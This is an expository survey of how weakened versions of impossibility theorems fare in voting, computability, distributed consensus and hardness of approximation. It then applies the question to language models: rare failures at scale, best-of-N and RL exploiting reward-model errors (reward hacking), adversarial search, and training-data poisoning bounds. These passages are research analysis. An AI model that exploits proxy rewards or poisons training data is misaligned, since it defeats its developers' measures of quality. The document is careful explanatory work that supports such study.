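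| Relaxation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised rules, no gain allowed | Only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules | Honesty must be best on every profile and for all utilities |
| Gains up to ε, much larger than 1/n | Approximations to any rule, within a small share of ballots | Noise spreads each change of winner over many ballots |
| Gains up to ε, much smaller than 1/n | No close approximation to plurality | At most n ballots must move the winning probability from 0 to 1 |
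| Only lies that help under all utilities count | Rules arbitrarily close to plurality or Copeland | A negligible loss for the voter's favourite disqualifies a lie |
| Uniform belief | Many deterministic rules | The voter expects every alternative to do equally well |
| All independent, identical beliefs | Only rules close to random dictatorship, if they treat voters alike and can elect unanimous favourites | What holds on average for every belief holds on every profile |
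| Coarse beliefs and utilities, many voters | Rules similar to repeated run-offs | No voter expects a result near an elimination margin |
| One fixed belief, gain tending to zero | Plurality and many others | A single ballot rarely matters in a large electorate |

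## When approximation helps and fails in computing

Whether a weaker form of strategyproofness admits useful voting rules depends on what it gives up. The same is true of impossibility results in computing. One can let an algorithm skip a few inputs, run forever with probability zero, return a slightly worse solution, or make mistakes on rare inputs. Each relaxation helps greatly with some problems and not at all with others.

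### The halting problem

The halting problem is to predict whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly for every program. But in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) found a fast algorithm that does it for almost every program in one common model of computation.

In this model, a head moves along a tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A program with s states is a table that lists, for each state and each symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. In place of a next state, the table can list "halt". The tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves off that end, the computation breaks off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting.

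The algorithm runs the program until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already used. It gives the correct answer in the first two cases and no answer in the third. The run takes at most about s steps.

It nearly always succeeds because a randomly chosen program with many states keeps entering new ones for a long time. The run has not yet used the table entries for a new state, so the head is equally likely to move left or right, as in a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off the end with probability 1. It does so within 100 steps about 92% of the time.

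A random program with s states first repeats a state after roughly √s steps, and by a rough calculation the algorithm leaves about 0.8/s^(1/4) of such programs undecided. That is 8% of programs with 10,000 states and 0.8% of those with 100 million. Nearly all the programs it decides fall off the tape, and very few halt. The programs that people write to compute something are among the small share that don't fall off.

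*On the strongly generic undecidability of the Halting Problem* (Rybalov, 2007) showed that no algorithm that may give no answer but never gives a wrong one can make the share of programs left undecided shrink exponentially fast as the number of states, s, grows. This is because programs can be padded with useless states. If a program has five states, adding 995 more that it never enters doesn't change its behavior, whatever the table entries for the extra states are. The ways of filling in those entries produce about one in 10^36 of all programs with 1,000 states, since only ten table entries are fixed and each has 4,004 possible values.

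An algorithm that left only one program in 2^1000 undecided would have to answer for at least one of these copies, and that answer would also be right for the original. In general, the share of s-state programs that are copies of a fixed program falls only as a power of s, so an exponentially small undecided share eventually becomes too small to contain them all. One could therefore decide any program by running the algorithm on larger and larger copies until it answered, which would contradict Turing's theorem. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, extended the result to many other questions about programs. They also found problems that remain undecidable on every set containing almost all inputs, however slowly the set's share approaches 1.

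The positive result depends on the machine model. If the tape has no end, the head can't fall off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov could not say whether a similar algorithm exists for that model. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still described the question as open. The algorithm's success also depends partly on how the inputs are written. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if every text with a syntax error counts as a C++ program that does nothing, then almost every program is trivial. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) makes the general point that if an algorithm solves infinitely many cases of a problem, the inputs can be recoded so that those cases make up almost all of them.

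Bienvenu and colleagues therefore considered programming languages that don't waste space in this way. They call a language optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. For such a language, every algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on a share of programs that stays above some positive constant as programs get longer.

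The proof uses the number H of programs of at most L bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could run all these programs until H of them had halted, list their outputs, and name a string that none of them produces. H therefore can't have a description much shorter than L bits, because a program of at most L bits could then use it to produce that string. If an algorithm for deciding which programs halt failed on only one program in 2^d, counting its positive answers would give H with an error of about 2^(L−d), and about L − d more bits would correct the error. For large d, that description of H would be too short, so the algorithm can't fail that rarely.

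When an impossibility seems to disappear on almost all inputs, one can therefore ask: **would the easy cases still be the majority if people wrote the inputs differently, and do they include the cases anyone cares about?**

### Agreement when a computer may crash

Several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to settle on one of these values by exchanging messages. Aspnes, in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, lists three conditions:

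- **Agreement.** All computers that decide choose the same value.
- **Termination.** Every computer that doesn't crash eventually decides.
- **Validity.** The chosen value is one that some computer started with.

If messages between computers always arrive but can take arbitrarily long, no computer can tell whether another has crashed or is only slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that in this setting, no deterministic consensus protocol can guarantee agreement, validity and termination if even one computer may crash.

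The proof follows a scheduler that chooses which message arrives next and tries to keep both outcomes possible. Some set of starting values must leave the outcome open. Otherwise, if we changed the starting values from all 0 to all 1 one computer at a time, a single change would switch the outcome from certain 0 to certain 1. But the computer whose value changed might crash at once, and the others would then have to reach the same decision in both cases.

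The scheduler can then deliver every message, perhaps after a delay, without ever settling the outcome. If it couldn't, there would be a moment when the order of two events determined the outcome. The order can't matter if the events are at different computers, because either order leads to the same state. If both events involve the same computer, suppose it stops just before them. The others must decide without it, which contradicts the fact that both outcomes are still possible if it later resumes. The resulting run goes on forever, even though no computer in it crashes.

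Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, had already published a way around the theorem, which had circulated before its journal publication. His protocol lets computers toss coins, and it works as long as fewer than half of them crash. With five computers and up to two crashes, each round has two stages:

1. Each computer sends its current value to all the others and waits for three votes, which may include its own. If all three are the same, it proposes that value. If not, it sends a blank.
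2. Each computer waits for three of these second messages. If all three propose a value, it decides on that value. If only one or two do, it adopts the value for the next round. If all three are blank, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

Two computers can't propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs three of the five votes. If one computer decides, at least three have made the same proposal, so any computer that receives messages from three computers gets that proposal at least once. All the computers then vote for that value in the next round and decide.

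If the scheduler can't read the messages, the coin tosses in any round bring all five computers to the same value with probability at least 1/16. The chance that they still differ after 100 rounds is below 0.2%, and the chance that they differ forever is zero. The protocol also works against a scheduler that sees everything, but the analysis is much harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2022), over 15 years passed before Marcos Aguilera and Sam Toueg proved that the expected number of rounds is finite, with a bound of order 2^(2n) for n computers. Ben-Or showed that when at most on the order of √n computers can crash, the expected number of rounds doesn't grow with n, because random tosses often give one value a lead larger than the number of missing votes.

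The endless runs that Fischer and colleagues constructed must still exist, because if every sequence of coin tosses led to a decision, one could write a fixed sequence into the program and obtain a deterministic protocol that always decides, which they proved impossible. But an endless run requires the tosses to go wrong infinitely many times.

Aspnes explains why the same relaxation does nothing for agreement or validity. Any violation of these conditions happens after finitely many steps and therefore finitely many tosses, so it has a positive probability. Requiring agreement with probability 1 is then the same as requiring it always. The question to ask of another impossibility is: **does a failure need an endless run of bad luck, or can it happen after a few steps?**

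### Allowing more than one decision

One can relax agreement instead of termination. Soma Chaudhuri proposed k-set agreement, in which the computers may reach up to k different decisions. This is easy if at most k − 1 computers can crash. A chosen group of k computers broadcast their starting values, and every computer adopts the first value it receives. At least one of the k survives to send its value, and at most k different values are broadcast.

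Deterministic protocols can't guarantee at most k different decisions if k computers may crash. Saks and Zaharoglou proved in *Wait-Free k-Set Agreement Is Impossible* that n computers with a shared memory can't guarantee fewer than n different decisions if any number of them may crash. They credit Elizabeth Borowsky and Eli Gafni with the version for k crashes. So allowing one more decision makes it possible to tolerate exactly one more crash.

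The reason is easiest to see with two computers, P and Q, that start with 0 and 1. Each writes what it knows to the shared memory and then reads everything there. Three things can happen:

| Order | P sees | Q sees |
|---|---|---|
| P goes first | only its own value | both values |
| Both go together | both values | both values |
| Q goes first | both values | only its own value |

If P sees only its own value, it has to decide 0, because Q may have crashed before doing anything. For the same reason, Q has to decide 1 if it sees only its own value. The four possible views form a chain in which any two neighbours can occur in the same run: P sees only its own value, Q sees both, P sees both, Q sees only its own value. The decisions are 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so somewhere two neighbours differ, and in the run containing both, P and Q disagree. Another round of communication replaces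 each link with three shorter ones, but the decision still has to change from 0 to 1 somewhere along the chain.

With three computers that start with 0, 1 and 2, the chain becomes a triangle divided into smaller triangles. Each corner of a small triangle represents one computer's view and is labeled with that computer's decision. The three corners together represent one possible run. At each corner of the large triangle, a computer has seen only its own value and must choose it. Along an outer side, only two computers have taken part, so only their two values can appear as labels.

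Sperner's lemma guarantees that a triangle labelled in this way contains a small triangle with all three labels. In the proof, every edge between a 0 and a 1 is a door. The outer side that runs from 0 to 1 has an odd number of doors, and the other two outer sides have none. A walk enters through an outer door and keeps going through new doors. A small triangle with a door has exactly one other door unless its third corner is labelled 2, so each walk either leaves through another outer door or stops in a triangle labelled 0, 1, 2. Walks that leave use up the outer doors in pairs, and the number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk must stop inside. In the run represented by the triangle where it stops, the three computers make three different decisions, so even 2-set agreement fails.

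Saks and Zaharoglou compare this to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point fixed. For k = 1 the argument takes place on a line, for k = 2 on a triangle, and each further increase in k adds a dimension. *Why Extension-Based Proofs Fail* (Alistarh and Aspnes, 2018) shows that, in one such model, building an endless run step by step, as Fischer and colleagues did, can't prove the result when k is at least 2. *Easy Impossibility Proofs for k-Set Agreement in Message Passing Systems* (Biely, Robinson and Schmid, 2011) avoids topology in several message-passing models by reducing the problem to ordinary consensus in part of the system.

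The topological argument guarantees only one bad run. After ten rounds, the chain for P and Q has 3^10 = 59,049 links, and the two computers can be programmed to disagree on just one of them, the run where they act at the same time in every round. If the three possible orders are equally likely in each round, the chance of disagreement is one in 59,049. Random timing therefore makes this failure rare, but a scheduler designed to cause it only has to keep the two computers in step.

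If the cases with a forced answer still surround the others after the condition is weakened, the same obstacle may arise in a higher dimension.

### Satisfying most of the constraints

Bartholdi and colleagues encoded an NP-complete puzzle called 3-SAT as a tournament. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", here with three different variables in each. A natural relaxation is to satisfy most of the clauses instead of all.

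Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its terms are false, which has probability 1/8. Setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses, guarantees at least this fraction. With 800 clauses, this method satisfies at least 700.

In some formulas, no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses. One example consists of the eight clauses formed by negating some, all or none of the variables in "x or y or z", because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Other formulas can be satisfied completely, but Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that even for these, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies any fixed share of the clauses above 7/8, such as 90%. This means that a fast method for finding one would also solve every NP-complete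 problem quickly.

Such a theorem is hard to prove because an unsatisfiable formula may be very close to satisfiable. If a formula has a million clauses and the best assignment violates only one, an algorithm that satisfies 99% of clauses can't distinguish it from a satisfiable formula. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, solves this problem with a fast translation that keeps satisfiable formulas satisfiable and turns unsatisfiable ones into formulas where every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses.

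Irit Dinur later found a proof that builds up this share gradually. It starts with a network whose links are constraints between pairs of variables, and repeats three steps:

1. Rewire the network so that it is well connected and each variable appears in only a few constraints.
2. Let each variable store a claimed value for every variable near it. Replace the old constraints with new ones that follow short walks through the network and check every constraint and claim along the way. Many walks pass through any one violated constraint, so a larger share of the new constraints fail.
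3. The stored lists are now long. Encode them so that a check needs to read only a few bits, with the help of tests like the linearity test.

Each repetition roughly doubles the share of violated constraints, up to a fixed limit, and enlarges the network by a constant factor. Ten repetitions raise the share from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The number of repetitions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, so the final network still has polynomial size.

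Håstad then sharpened the gap, using equations that fix whether the sum of three bits is odd or even. Random bits satisfy half of such equations. He showed that even if some solution satisfies 99% of them, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 51%. This result carries over to 3-SAT because each equation can be replaced with four clauses, each excluding one wrong combination of bits. If the equation fails, exactly one of its four clauses fails. So if half of the equations fail, one clause in eight fails, which gives the 7/8 figure. Håstad needed a further argument for formulas that can be satisfied completely.

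Relaxing a problem can also make it harder. If all the equations can hold at once, eliminating variables quickly finds a solution. If only 99% can, this method fails, and no known fast algorithm does much better than guessing.

Håstad's theorem concerns the hardest formulas, and programs often do better on those that arise in practice. For other impossibility results, its proof suggests that accepting a few violations may not make the problem any easier if the problem can be translated so that a single violation becomes many.

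### Solving almost every case of the permanent

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. If each row stands for a worker, each column for a job, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. The determinant differs only in the signs of some products and is easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is at least as hard as solving any NP-complete problem.

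Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that finding the permanent of almost every matrix is no easier than finding it for every matrix. He worked with remainders after division by a prime p, so there are finitely many matrices of a given size and one can draw them uniformly at random.

To compute the permanent of an m × m matrix A, we draw a uniformly random matrix R. For each t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the matrix A + tR is also uniformly random, whatever A is. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most m, so its values at m + 1 points determine it, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A.

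For example, take p = 7 and let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which leaves remainder 3. To recover this from other matrices, suppose that R has rows (2, 1) and (5, 3):

| t | A + tR, remainders modulo 7 | Permanent modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3), (1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (5, 4), (6, 3) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 5), (4, 6) | 6 |

Here the permanent is a quadratic in t, and every quadratic f satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives 9 − 12 + 6 = 3, the correct answer, without computing the permanent of A directly.

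For a 100 × 100 matrix, the method needs 101 values, so p must be larger than 101. If an algorithm is wrong on one matrix in 1,000, all 101 of its answers are right with probability at least 89.9%. Repeating the process with new random matrices and taking the most common result turns an algorithm that solves 99.9% of cases into a randomised algorithm that solves every case with near certainty. For ordinary whole numbers, one does the calculation for several primes and combines the remainders. Later researchers showed that an algorithm that is right far less often is enough, by correcting wrong answers the way error-correcting codes repair damaged messages.

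Here the answer for any difficult matrix can be worked out from the answers for random ones, whereas in the halting problem on a one-way tape, the difficult programs can make up a vanishing share of inputs. The argument requires matrices that are uniformly random modulo p, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm for most matrices of zeros and ones. For any other problem where the answer on every input can be worked out from the answers on random inputs, giving up a small share of cases gains nothing.

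Giving up exactness helps when computing the permanent of a matrix. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised algorithm that estimates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries in polynomial time. The estimate can be made accurate to within any fixed percentage, such as 1%, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

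## Why rare failures matter when inputs are searched or optimised

A bound on the average failure rate assumes that inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution. It predicts harm poorly if a system runs billions of times, if someone selects its outputs using a flawed score, or if an adversary or a training process searches for inputs that make it fail.

### Volume

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million. A test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of revealing this, but a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily.

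If 1,000 tests produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A system handling a billion requests a day could still fail three million times a day at that rate. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

When a single failure would be a disaster, the relevant risk is the chance of at least one failure. If n independent requests each fail with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a billion requests a day, keeping it below 1% over a year requires p to be below about one in 36 trillion.

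Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did, and extrapolate how high the largest of these probabilities will be in a larger set of queries. They found that the logarithm of this largest probability roughly follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 fails once in 10^8 attempts and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10^4. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is one failure in 10^2 attempts for the worst query in 10,000 and one in ten for the worst in 100,000.

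The forecasts based on 900 test queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries in 86% of misuse cases. The method assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution.

### Selection

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

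Suppose that a share p of answers are flawed in a way that the reward model mistakes for excellence, so it scores them above all others. Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the N is flawed, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a reward model wrongly scores a share p of answers above all others, best-of-N sampling returns one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about N times the original share while Np is small. Mistakes in the other direction become rarer. If the model wrongly scores a share p of answers below all others, best-of-N returns one only when all N samples are of that type, which has probability p^N.

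Now suppose that 0.1% of answers are flawed, 10% are truly excellent and the rest are ordinary, and that the reward model ranks them in that order:

| N | Returns a flawed answer | Returns an excellent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 64.5% |
| 44 | 4.3% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.005% |

Selection raises true quality up to N = 44 and then lowers it, although the average score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in its setting, true quality has at most one peak. It also gives a way to locate the peak, but this requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known.

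True quality doesn't have to collapse under selection. If quality and scoring error are independent normal variables with the same spread, on average half of the winning answer's score above the mean comes from real quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the known result that the average maximum of N standard normal variables never exceeds √(2 ln N) and is close to it for large N. The actual averages are about 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.9 for N = 10,000, so the chosen answer's true quality averages about 1.8 and 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. Selection causes a collapse when overrated answers outnumber good ones among the very highest scores, even if they are rare overall.

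### Search

An adversary who can alter inputs needs only one failure near her starting input. In high dimensions, such a failure usually exists because of concentration of measure.

Take strings of n bits, all equally likely, and suppose that a system fails on a share p of them. Let D be the number of bits one must change to turn a given string into a failure. Changing one bit changes D by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, such a quantity falls t or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for rising t or more above it. Since D is zero with probability p, its average can't exceed √(n·ln(1/p)/2). Therefore all but a share q of strings lie within

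√(n·ln(1/p)/2) + √(n·ln(1/q)/2)

bit changes of a failure.

With n = 10,000, p = 10^(-6) and q = 1%, this is 263 + 152 = 415. So someone can turn 99% of strings into failures by changing the right 415 bits in each, about 4% of the string. For comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 bits.

The bound is not far from the best possible. If the system fails on strings with at least 5,238 ones, its failure rate is about one in a million, and 99% of strings are within about 354 changes of a failure. A theorem of Lawrence Harper shows that no set of failures making up the same share of all strings can be harder to reach.

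Random changes don't have this effect. Flipping 415 randomly chosen bits of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string, which still fails with probability one in a million. This is why smoothed analysis can give reassuring results about inputs that an adversary could easily exploit if she acted after the noise was added.

Rarity gives little protection against someone who knows which bits to change. The random search for manipulations of a voting rule worked only if manipulations were at most polynomially rare. But failures with probability 10^(-100), which random sampling would never find, still lie within 1,225 bit changes of 99% of the strings. The inequality only shows that these failures exist nearby. Finding them may be hard without guidance, because there are more than 10^700 ways to choose 415 bits out of 10,000.

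*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applies this argument to classifiers. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly distributed 10,000-bit inputs, then 99% of inputs are within 304 bit flips of a misclassified input. The number of flips grows only with the square root of the input length, so for million-bit inputs it is about 0.3% of the bits. The result holds for any classifier and for many other input distributions, including any with independent coordinates.

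The same reasoning also applies to training data. If a learning algorithm draws a million independent examples and has a one-in-a-million chance of some bad outcome, then replacing at most 2,628 well-chosen examples is enough, on average, to cause that outcome. The replacements can all be correctly labelled.

Real images, however, are not spread out like uniform strings. To see how much this matters, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched two image collections for sets of images that grow as little as possible when every pixel may change slightly. A classifier that erred only on such a set would be hard to fool. They compared these sets with classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist small changes:

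| Images | Share in the set | Share after small changes | Trained classifier's error rate | Its error rate after small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

Concentration could account for most of the classifier's vulnerability on the digits, but it leaves nearly half unexplained on the photographs. Both are upper estimates of the vulnerability that concentration makes unavoidable, because a better search might find sets that grow even less. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), later estimates strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the problem. Still, there may be no practical learning algorithm that can find a classifier whose errors form a set that grows so little.

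### Proxies that are safe to optimise

Reinforcement learning also involves a search, in which a system tries out behaviours and moves towards those that earn more reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value is the average total reward it earns. Designers usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy according to the proxy can never make it worse according to the true reward. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's values under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

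J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A reward function is trivial if all policies have the same value under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem is that any two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent or hackable over the set of all policies, including randomised ones.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth one point, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot can't randomise, this is harmless. A plan that does better on the proxy gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom and loses at most one from the kitchen, so its true value is never lower. With a coin toss, this is no longer true:

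| Plan | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and toss a coin to decide on the attic | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions are not equivalent, some small change in these frequencies raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because those policies still allow small changes in every direction.

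With a finite list of policies, non-trivial unhackable proxies exist that are not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line, a condition Skalse and colleagues had missed. They always do if there is one situation and two actions, because a policy is then just the probability of taking the first action. Two non-trivial reward functions therefore either agree on every comparison of policies or disagree on every one.

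This impossibility is exact, so a single reversal, however small, makes a pair hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* tries the first suggestion on world models, which a system uses to predict the results of its actions. An exact theorem like that of Skalse and colleagues holds there too. But suppose we count only reversals where the gap between the two policies exceeds g both in the model and in reality. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and in every situation the model's predicted probability of any event is off by at most d. No reversal of this size can occur if the system effectively plans at most

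½·(1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/d))

steps ahead. For g = 0.1 and d = 0.001, that is about 10 steps, and a model ten times as accurate allows about 32. Here the relaxation does escape the impossibility, because the limit on the model's error applies in every situation, including those that only an optimiser would reach.

### Low average error and high regret

A uniform error bound also limits the loss from optimising a learned reward. *PoEM* (2026) notes that if two rewards differ by at most some amount on every response, any policy's values under them differ by at most that amount. A policy that maximises a proxy accurate to within 0.01 on every response therefore has a regret, or loss compared with the best policy, of at most 0.02.

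But developers usually measure a reward model's error on average, over responses from the model they started with, known as the base policy. Suppose there are two possible actions:

| Action | Base policy takes it | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.99% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.01% of the time | 0 | 1 |

The proxy's average error is 0.0001, but the policy that maximises the proxy always takes B and has a regret of 0.9. If the base policy took B less often, the average error would be smaller and the regret would be the same.

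The error grows because optimisation makes B 10,000 times as likely. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y from the new policy, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the new and base policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average error is at most √(C·s), where s is the average squared error under the base policy. In the example, C = 10,000 and s = 0.0001, so the bound is 1, which equals the error on B. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a coefficient of this kind as an amplification factor for reward-model error.

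A cleverer way to use the proxy can't always avoid the loss. Suppose the reward model scores both actions 0.5. Action A is worth 0.5, but B could be worth either 0 or 1. The scores don't show which, so any method must choose B with the same probability q in both cases. Its expected regret is 0.5q if B is worth 0 and 0.5(1 − q) if B is worth 1, so in one of the two cases it is at least 0.25, even though the average squared error is only 0.000025.

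Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. For any method of choosing responses and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible for the base policy, there are a true reward and a reward model with average squared error s such that the regret, compared with some policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C, is at least

¼·√(C·s).

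More computation doesn't remove this limit. Doing better requires a more accurate reward model or a base policy that already gives good responses reasonably often.

### When regularisation restores a guarantee

The damage depends on how far the new policy moves from the base policy, so a natural remedy is to limit or penalise that movement. Best-of-N already limits it to some extent, because it can't make any response more than N times as likely. Its average error is therefore at most N times that of the base policy. In the first two-action example, best-of-100 chooses B only about 1% of the time, but it would choose a truly better response just as rarely if that response were as unlikely as B under the base policy.

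Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large, and that even the best N doesn't achieve the lowest possible regret under realistic conditions. They therefore penalise the coverage coefficient itself, which is equivalent to a chi-squared penalty. With the right penalty, their method matches the lower bound on regret up to a constant factor, and drawing more responses doesn't make it worse. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased under best-of-N, but didn't fall under their method.

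A more common choice is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from the new policy π. The logarithm makes the penalty for large shifts towards rare responses much smaller. A policy that always gives a response the base policy gives one time in a million has a coverage coefficient of 1,000,000 but a KL divergence of only 13.8.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls at least exponentially with their size. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the base policy.

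Suppose that a useless response scores 1,000 and ordinary responses score about zero. A new policy that gives the useless response 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10. If the base policy gives that response once in a million times, the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.08. If scores instead had an exponential tail, the response's base probability would be about e^(−1000) and the divergence would be about 9.9, so a penalty of weight 1 on the divergence would nearly cancel the gain.

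Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that looked light-tailed, but they caution that heavy tails are common in real applications, so rewards from other sources may behave differently.

According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a policy can come close to the optimum only if the KL penalty is weak. In the training method the paper analyses, a penalty this weak pushes back strongly only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially.

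*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead changes where developers measure the reward model's error. It bounds the regret in terms of the error on the responses that people label and how well those responses cover the policies between the one optimal for the learned reward and the one optimal for the true reward. It then chooses which responses to label so that this coverage is as good as possible. The true reward is unknown, so developers have to assume that it belongs to some set of rewards, and the guarantee covers only that set.

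## Impossibility claims about AI systems and their approximate versions

Regret bounds compare a learned reward with a true one. If the true reward is meant to express what a group of people want, it may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle. This is one of three impossibility claims about AI systems that have both exact and approximate versions. The other two are that language models must sometimes state falsehoods, and that risk scores can't treat two groups fairly in every respect.

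### When one score can represent the majority

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns scores that fit their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, asked when scores can agree with the majority on every pair. If there are no ties, this is possible exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, each response would have to score higher than the next, so the first would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any scores that decrease down the ranking agree with them.

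To find out how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues use the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator fills her ranking from the top, and picks each next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. Equal weights give impartial culture. If there are n ≥ 3 annotators and all the weights lie between fixed bounds A and B, the probability of a cycle among k responses is at least

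1 − c₁·exp(−c₂k),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive and don't depend on k.

The proof treats each annotator's ranking as the result of a race. Every response gets an independent random finishing time, which tends to be shorter for larger weights, and the order of arrival has exactly the distribution that the Luce model requires. Now split the responses into groups of three. Different groups involve different finishing times, so cycles in them are independent events. If each group has a cycle with probability at least q, the chance that no group has one is at most (1 − q)^(k/3) when k is a multiple of 3. (With four annotators, the proof uses groups of four responses, because ties get in the way.)

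With three annotators and equal weights, q is 1/18. The probability of a cycle is then at least 43% for 30 responses and at least 99.7% for 300.

When the weights are unequal, the proof's lower bound, q ≥ (A²/(6B²))^n, shrinks exponentially with the number of annotators n. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound is one in 13,824 for three annotators and about one in 10^138 for 100. This decline partly reflects a real drop in how often cycles appear. Any annotator is more likely than not to prefer the response with the larger weight, so a large enough panel almost always ranks the responses by weight. Suppose there are ten responses, each with a weight 10% above the next. With 10,000 annotators, a cycle appears in fewer than one panel in 100,000.

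According to the theorem, cycles become certain as the number of responses grows with the number of annotators fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) incorrectly cites it as showing that cycles become certain as the pool of annotators grows.

### How many majorities a score must contradict

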